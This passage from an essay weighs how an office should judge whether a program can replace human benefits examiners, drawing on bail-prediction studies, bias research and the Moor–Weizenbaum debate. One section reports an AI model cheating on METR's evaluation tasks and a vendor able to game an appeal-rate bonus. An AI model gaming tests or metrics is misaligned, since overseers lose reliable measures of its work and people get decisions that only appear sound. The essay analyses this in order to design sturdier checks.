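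Equal quality wouldn't make a machine indistinguishable either. If readers preferred each side's answers half the time, quality would give them no clue, but they might still recognise the machine by its vocabulary or the length of its answers. Aharoni and colleagues' result doesn't show which of these clues people used, and they acknowledge explanations other than superior quality. If people can recognise a program's letters by their clarity, that gives a benefits office no reason to reject it.

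Later studies have found similar preferences. In *The Moral Turing Test* (2024), Basile Garcia, Crystal Qian and Stefano Palminteri had 230 people evaluate moral judgements by humans and language models. They tended to prefer the models' judgements, but were less likely to agree with a judgement if they believed a machine had made it. This fits the earlier experiments with surgery and missile strikes, so a blind test can overstate how willingly applicants would accept the same letter if they knew it came from a program.

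Danica Dillion and colleagues used a more demanding comparison in *AI Language Model Rivals Expert Ethicist in Perceived Moral Expertise* (2025). Americans rated advice from GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by a professional philosopher.

These studies support the second step of Volokh's argument for short pieces of moral writing, if ordinary readers are the right judges of quality. They don't test how a model behaves when it has to act, which Allen and colleagues wanted to capture by comparing actions instead of conversation. Developers also commonly train language models on people's ratings of their answers, so high ratings may partly reflect training to please raters. The benefits office could reduce this problem by giving the panel the full files as well as the letters, and by including some cases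 where the most sympathetic letter reaches the wrong decision.

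## How a criterion states what the replacement is for

Some applicants to the benefits office may want the right decision, while others want a person to consider their case, and a program may be able to provide only the first. The manager therefore has to decide what she wants the replacement to achieve before she picks a measure or a margin. Otherwise, she will still favour some aims over others through the numbers she picks, but nobody will have discussed those aims.

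### Adequacy for a purpose

Philosophers of science have a similar idea about scientific models. Scientists simplify or leave things out of their models on purpose, so they know that most of them are false in some respects. Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, argues that people should judge a model by whether it is adequate for a particular purpose, and not just by how accurately and completely it represents the world. She intends her definitions to cover other tools too, so the office can apply them to its program.

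Parker distinguishes a tool's success on one occasion from its reliability in a type of use. A tool is adequate in the second sense if people who use it in a certain way, in certain circumstances, are very likely to achieve their purpose. A replacement criterion needs this second sense because the office wants to hand over thousands of applications. Parker adds that how likely success has to be can depend on how important the purpose is.

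On her account, a model's adequacy depends jointly on what it represents, who uses it, how they use it, the circumstances and the goal. A model with very accurate equations can fail as an explanation if the equations are too complicated for its users to follow. Similarly, a program that decides typed applications well might be inadequate in an office where most applicants send photographs of handwritten forms.

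Calling the program inadequate because it fails on bad photographs doesn't commit the office to changing the program, a point Parker makes about models. The office might do better to buy a scanner. When nobody can tell whether a tool is adequate, Parker suggests looking for a related purpose that is easier to achieve. If no affordable trial could show that the program decides hard claims correctly, a trial might still show that it reliably spots incomplete ones.

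In *Non-epistemic values and scientific assessment*, Lusk and Elliott (2022) use this approach to explain how values other than truth can enter a scientific assessment. They say the assessment arguably has to include goals that philosophers have traditionally kept out of science. For the office, these would include saving money or sparing applicants a long wait.

### Why no criterion is neutral

The manager can't avoid the argument about purposes by choosing a neutral criterion, because she has to take a side in that argument to fill in the criterion's parts.

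Every measure leaves something out. The agreement rate doesn't show whether the examiners were right, and a panel's verdict on accuracy doesn't cover how long applicants waited. When the office has people label old files to train a program, the wording of the question affects what the program learns. Answers to "Is this document late?" teach it to recognise a fact, while answers to "Should this late document count against the applicant?" teach it to make a judgement. *Judging facts, judging norms* warns that people often assume factual labels are good enough for training a program to make judgements, and points out that courts already use factual predictions about reoffending to reach judgements about bail and sentencing.

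What the replacement is compared against determines whose standards remain in use, including unofficial ones such as the examiners' grace period for late documents. The manager's original rule of 95% agreement works quite well if the purpose is to change as little as possible.

The margin puts a price on errors. Suppose the program costs 50 less per application than an examiner, and each additional wrong decision costs L. The saving covers the extra errors as long as

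extra error rate × L ≤ 50

If the manager counts only the staff time spent on appeals and corrections, L might be 500, and she can accept a program that is ten percentage points less accurate than the examiners. If she also counts the income that families lose, L might be 5,000, and the margin is one point. She cannot learn from a trial which value to use. Anyone setting the allowance ε in the Alternative Annotator Test faces the same difficulty.

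How much harm an error does also depends on local circumstances. *What do we loose when machines take the decisions?* (Bolander, 2019) describes Danish software that listens to emergency calls and warns the person answering if it detects signs of cardiac arrest. It raises quite a few false alarms and misses some real cases, but with its help staff detect more cardiac arrests, though they also send out a few more ambulances. That trade-off is worthwhile where ambulances are available. In a district with only one, a false alarm could keep it from another patient, and the same error rates might lead to deaths. The software only assists staff, but a program that dispatched ambulances by itself would involve the same trade-off.

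Requiring the program to do at least as well as the examiners on every measure avoids having to weigh cost against accuracy, or accuracy against speed. But someone still has to choose the measures. The requirement also favours keeping the examiners, since a program that prevented 60 wrongful refusals a month would fail if its letters took a day longer to arrive.

### One program, four purposes

Suppose an examiner and a program each decide the same 1,000 applications. A panel finds the examiner right on 930 and the program right on 900. The program costs the office 10 per application and the examiner costs 60. A wrong decision costs another 500 on average. The office also submits copies of some applications under different names to see whether they get the same decision. The table shows how the program does under criteria for four purposes.

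| Purpose | Measure | Requirement | Examiners | Program | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cutting cost | Cost to the office per application, including errors | At least 25% below the examiners | 95 | 60 | Passes |
| Treating like cases alike | Share of copied files that get the same decision as the original | At least as high as the examiners | 86% | 99% | Passes |
| Deciding correctly in law | Share of decisions the panel finds right under the regulations | Less than two points below the examiners | 93% | 90% | Fails |
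| Giving applicants a hearing | Share of refused applicants who could first answer the case against them | At least as high as the examiners | 70% | 10% | Fails |

The cost result depends on whose costs the office includes. If a wrong decision costs everyone affected a total of 5,000, the examiners cost 60 + 0.07 × 5,000 = 410 per application and the program costs 10 + 0.10 × 5,000 = 510. Replacing the examiners, which was meant to save money, would then raise the total cost per application by 24%.

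The program's high consistency doesn't make its decisions legally correct. If it misreads the rule on self-employed income, it will do so for every self-employed applicant and give like cases the same wrong answer. The examiners are less consistent, partly because some of them read the rule correctly and others don't.

The vendor could probably fix the last failure by having the program write to every applicant before refusing her and consider her reply. That would be enough if a hearing means a chance to correct the file. But if a hearing requires a person to listen, as supporters of a right to a human decision might say, no program can pass, and the manager should find this out before she pays for a trial.

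Most offices have several purposes, so a criterion can use one as the main measure and make the others conditions. A public office has good reason to put the law first, since it has authority to grant or refuse benefits only under the regulations. A company choosing a program to sort its own post could reasonably put cost first.

### Bail decisions in New York

Comparing a program with people should be easier when the law names the decision's purpose. New York law requires judges deciding bail to consider only whether the defendant will return to court. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used this rule to compare judges with a program in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2018).

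Their data covered 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges released 73.6% of them, and 15.2% of those released failed to appear in court. The researchers trained a program on part of the data to predict failure to appear from a defendant's age, current charge and criminal record. They then estimated what would have happened if the program had ranked other defendants by risk and released those with the lowest risk.

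In these New York figures, "crime" means failing to appear in court. At the judges' own release rate, the program would have reduced missed court dates by 24.7%. Alternatively, it could have kept missed court dates at the same level while jailing 15.4% of defendants instead of 26.4%, a reduction of about 42%. A reader who saw only the headline 24.7% reduction in crime could easily think it referred to offenses such as robbery.

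The estimates have a problem called selective labels. Nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if judges had released them. Kleinberg and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which judges jail every young defendant with a gang tattoo, but the data don't record tattoos. The young defendants they release would then behave well, and a program that learned from those cases would wrongly treat all young defendants as safe. D'Amour (2025) makes the general point in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data for judging a new system come from the decisions it is supposed to improve.

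Kleinberg and colleagues compared the program with judges without having to guess how jailed defendants would have behaved. New York assigns cases to judges more or less at random, and the most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants. The researchers knew how these released defendants later behaved, so they could calculate what would have happened if the program had jailed those it rated riskiest. Jailing another 6.6% of all defendants this way would have cut missed court dates by 20.1%. The next most lenient fifth of judges jailed that many more defendants than the most lenient fifth, but had only 9.9% fewer missed court dates.

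The 24.7% estimate requires guessing how some people the judges had jailed would have behaved if the program had released them. The researchers assumed they would have behaved like similar people who went free. They also tried the worst case, in which everyone the most lenient judges jailed would have missed court. The gain then fell to 58.3% of the original estimate, or about 14.4%, which matches the "at least 14.4%" that Hasday cites.

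The benefits office has a similar problem. It may check on people it pays and find that some didn't qualify, but it rarely hears again from those it refused. A program trained on what the office later learned would have much more information about wrongful grants than about wrongful refusals.

Kleinberg and colleagues also worried that judges might care about outcomes other than the one the program predicted, such as violent crime or racial equity. They call this problem omitted payoff bias, and they tested for it where they could. The program trained only on missed court dates would also have reduced rearrests by 11.1%. When they trained it on the most serious violent crimes instead, it could have reduced those by 57.3% and still done better than the judges on missed court dates. Black and Hispanic defendants made up 88.9% of those jailed under the judges and 90.1% under the program, and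 the researchers could hold that share at the judges' level with almost no loss in performance.

They show only that the program could reduce either missed court dates or time in jail without increasing the other, so they don't have to assign a value to either. The argument is strong, but it covers only the outcomes they could measure. Their data didn't include jobs or families, and a judge might release a defendant because of small children at home, even if the law doesn't mention them. They warn that it would be foolish to draw the same conclusion about sentencing from predictions of reoffending, because sentences also serve purposes such as deterrence and retribution.

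They also didn't propose to replace judges. They say that such predictions would surely be used as aids in practice, and that their figures only indicate how large the gains might be. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* describes a later study by the economist Ashesh Rambachan, which used the same number of New York decisions and estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. The article concludes that replacing judges would be 20% more accurate, which doesn't follow, because the share of judges who make mistakes is different from the share of decisions they get wrong. Rambachan stresses that whether replacement would be an improvement depends on the goals of the justice system.

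### What copying past decisions preserves

The program in the bail study learned from what defendants did, but many programs learn from people's decisions. A criterion based on agreement with those decisions favors programs trained this way.

Suppose the benefits examiners wrongly refuse 4% of qualified applicants with local surnames and 8% of equally qualified applicants with foreign ones. A program that matches all their decisions agrees with them perfectly, but it also refuses qualified applicants with foreign surnames twice as often as those with local ones.

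New York's bail decisions show how large such a gap can be. In *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) found that two-thirds of the difference in release rates between white and Black defendants was due to the disparate impact of the decisions. Judges released white and Black defendants with the same risk of misconduct at different rates, and a perfect copy of the judges would do the same.

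A copy can still improve on the original by being more consistent. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second program to predict whom the judges would jail, without giving it any data on the defendants' later conduct. When they used it to choose the additional 6.6% to jail, missed court dates fell by 13.4%, compared with 9.9% when the judges chose. They think the judges were reacting to uninformative things, perhaps a defendant's appearance or the judge's own mood, and that the copy left these out. But the copy can only smooth out influences that vary from one decision to the next, so it still learns a prejudice that affects most decisions.

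Training on outcomes gives a program a better chance of correcting a bias. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* presents a model in which inconsistent human decisions help. If a prejudiced manager sometimes hires people she would normally reject, a program can learn from the company's records of how well they did. In the model, programs usually reduce bias this way, but they remove it completely only under extreme conditions.

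Even then, bias can return through the inputs. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2024) show that a program trained only on released defendants can discriminate if its inputs differ systematically between white and Black defendants who would behave the same way. For instance, if the police patrol one neighbourhood more heavily, its residents may have longer records than equally law-abiding people elsewhere. Arnold and colleagues developed a way to measure and remove such differences, again using the near-random assignment of judges. The benefits office could at least compare error rates across groups, using a panel that hasn't seen the examiners' decisions.

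### Moor and Weizenbaum

The bail study treats the choice between judge and program as an empirical question once people agree on the goals. Moor defended this position in 1979. He claimed that people can gather evidence about how well a computer performs an intellectual task, and that for most tasks nobody yet knew whether computers would ever match humans.

The right evidence depends on the task. Someone who bets on horses either picks winners or doesn't, so a long record is enough to judge her by, and her explanations hardly matter. Nobody can count how many of a professor's grades are correct, so people have to look at how he justifies them. At the benefits office, the program's decisions about the savings limit can be checked as right or wrong, like the bets. Deciding whether someone had a good reason for a late document is more like grading, so the criterion should give more weight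 to the program's written reasons in those cases.

Moor thought people should use a computer wherever it serves their goals better, even for some decisions they would like to make themselves. He agreed that a computer telling people which shoe to put on first would make life worse for no benefit. But if a computer could save many lives by making certain medical decisions better than people do, he thought that would be a powerful argument for letting it decide. He made an exception for basic goals and values. People judge everything else by them, so if a computer changed them, people would have no further standard for checking whether it had chosen well.

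Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who created ELIZA, had taken the opposite view in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). In the passage that Moor quotes, Weizenbaum accepts that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and may get some of them right. But he insists that computers "ought not be given such tasks", because a computer is alien to human concerns and reaches its decisions on grounds that no human being should accept.

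Moor replied that this confuses a lack of information with a lack of competence. A doctor from outside a community may treat its illnesses better than anyone who lives there, and a computer may be very good at choosing drugs for infections even though it has never had one. If Weizenbaum meant that a computer could never justify its decisions acceptably, Moor thought he hadn't shown it, since a computer might one day support its rulings with detailed precedents or a superb theory of justice.

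Moor and Weizenbaum agree that a computer could reach correct decisions and that people should keep some matters for themselves. They disagree about whether good performance could ever be enough to justify giving a judge's work to a computer. For Moor, having a human judge is a means to ends such as justice and well-being, so evidence could show that a computer serves those ends better. Weizenbaum thinks some decisions about people belong to someone who shares their concerns, even if a computer has a better record. A test of the computer's performance couldn't settle this disagreement, because they disagree about whether such a test is relevant.

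Moor's reply works well against the claim that outsiders make bad decisions, but less well against the claim that some decisions aren't theirs to make. A woman might want her sister to decide whether doctors should turn off her life support, even if she knew a stranger would weigh the medical evidence better.

But on Moor's own view, a computer should not override people's basic values, and these may include being judged by another person. For tasks where people hold that value, he and Weizenbaum would reach the same practical conclusion. This leaves open which tasks those are. Few applicants would insist that a person compare their savings with a limit, but more might insist that a person decide whether their hardship is severe enough for an emergency grant.

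### When the criterion becomes the target

A criterion can stop working once somebody has a reason to score well on it. A vendor will adjust its program to pass a trial, and a program that learns from its scores may raise them without doing the job.

The way a test scores cheating can greatly change its result. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust, and the two larger ones are far above its sixteen-hour limit for reliable measurement.

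The estimate is lowest if cheated attempts count as failures and highest if they count as successes. Which choice makes sense depends on what the estimate is for. A company that wants to replace a programmer should count cheating as failure, because it would be left with software that passes its tests but doesn't work. Someone who wants to know what the model could do without cheating might exclude the cheated attempts, though this could bias the result if the model cheats mostly on tasks it can't do. A researcher studying how well models get around restrictions may be interested in the cheated attempts themselves.

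The benefits office could create a similar problem even if the program doesn't cheat. Suppose it pays the vendor a bonus if a tribunal overturns fewer than 2% of refusals. The vendor could earn the bonus by improving the decisions or by making refusal letters so discouraging that hardly anyone appeals. The office can make the second method harder by sending the tribunal a random sample of refusals without telling the vendor which ones. It should also change its test files regularly, because a program that has already processed the old ones may reproduce stored answers.

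### Who should set the criterion

Moor left the choice of basic values to people, but he didn't say which people should turn those values into a criterion. His warning about company layoffs shows why this matters. A spokesman announces that a computer has decided on a 20% layoff, when it only identified the 20% of employees with the least seniority. Someone in the company chose both the percentage and the rule, but the announcement conceals this.

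A good trial needs help from the makers of the program, who know its weaknesses best. But they want the program to pass, and they may not know what the buyer needs. *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling* (Wallis, 2026) uses an example from the study of microbes to argue that judging data by its adequacy for a purpose can work badly when the people who produce the data are separate from those who use it. A vendor that sells the same program to forty offices has a similar problem, because it can't test the program for every office's purposes, some of which it doesn't know.

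The buyer knows its own purposes and can run a trial on its own files. But it keeps the savings while other people are harmed by many of the errors. If the manager sets the margin alone, she has a strong incentive to put the cost of a wrong decision at 500 instead of 5,000. Johnson and Miller were concerned about this sort of conflict of interest.

Applicants suffer the consequences of errors, but they don't all want the same thing. Someone with no money for food may prefer a quick decision to a careful one, while someone with an unusual case may gladly wait for a hearing. People who have been refused are often the hardest to consult, though they know the most about how a wrongful refusal affects someone. Taxpayers also have a legitimate interest in how much the office spends.

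A sensible arrangement would have different people set different parts of the criterion. For a public office, the legislature or a regulator could rank the purposes and decide how heavily a wrongful refusal counts, after hearing from applicants and the groups that represent them. The manager could define the task and the case mix, since she knows which cases arrive each month. Somebody who gains nothing from the result should run the trial. The vendor would have to disclose known faults but would have no vote on the margin. The office should publish the whole criterion before the trial, for the same reason it should fix the allowance in advance.

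Having a legislature decide how to weigh the errors would be slower than letting the manager decide, and a legislature can also weigh them badly. But the people harmed by the errors would know what weight had been set and who to argue with about it.

### Rechecking after the examiners have gone

A program that passes today may fail in three years, because the law will change, new kinds of applicants will appear, and the vendor will update the program. As Moor held, people therefore have to keep questioning its competence, though he warned that economic incentives would discourage them. Full replacement also makes this harder in practice, because the examiners the program was compared with no longer work there.

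If the office keeps a few examiners on a random 5% of the applications, they decide 600 a year. If a panel checks those and 600 of the program's decisions, and finds both right about 93% of the time, the 95% interval for the difference in accuracy is about plus or minus three points. Narrowing it to two points would take around 1,250 decisions from each, which would take the examiners about two years. The office would therefore notice a serious decline fairly quickly but could miss a small one for a long time. The remaining examiners might also lose the skill that comes from seeing every kind of claim, or start to imitate the program, and then a steady gap between them and the program would no longer show that the program's quality had held up.

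Old files with the original examiners' decisions are cheaper to use. They show whether an update has made the program worse on past cases. They are little help in judging how it handles a new kind of claim, and after a change in the law the old decisions may be wrong.

The office can also stop comparing the program with examiners and hold it to a fixed threshold, such as requiring that the tribunal find 93% of randomly chosen decisions correct. This is reasonable once nobody plans to bring the examiners back. If the program should be compared with whoever would otherwise do the work, then after a few years that is no longer the old staff, but more likely a rival program or new hires who would need months of training.

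None of these checks will help much if the office never learns what happened to the people it refused. A standard remedy in machine learning is to try some actions at random and learn from the results. *On Consequentialism and Fairness* reports a proposal to add randomness to hiring algorithms, which could make them less biased over time. Granting benefits at random would be hard to defend to the people who weren't chosen. But the office could pick some refusals at random each month and have a person investigate them fully, by telephoning the applicant and asking for the missing papers. Nobody would be worse off for having been picked, and the office would find some of the wrongful refusals that no one appealed.

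The office also has to decide in advance what happens if the program fails a recheck. A condition that examiners can be back at work within a week can be met only while there are examiners to call. Keeping a few of them employed reduces the savings that may have been the reason for buying the program. An office that isn't willing to pay for this should set a stricter criterion at the start, because it may not be able to reverse the replacement.
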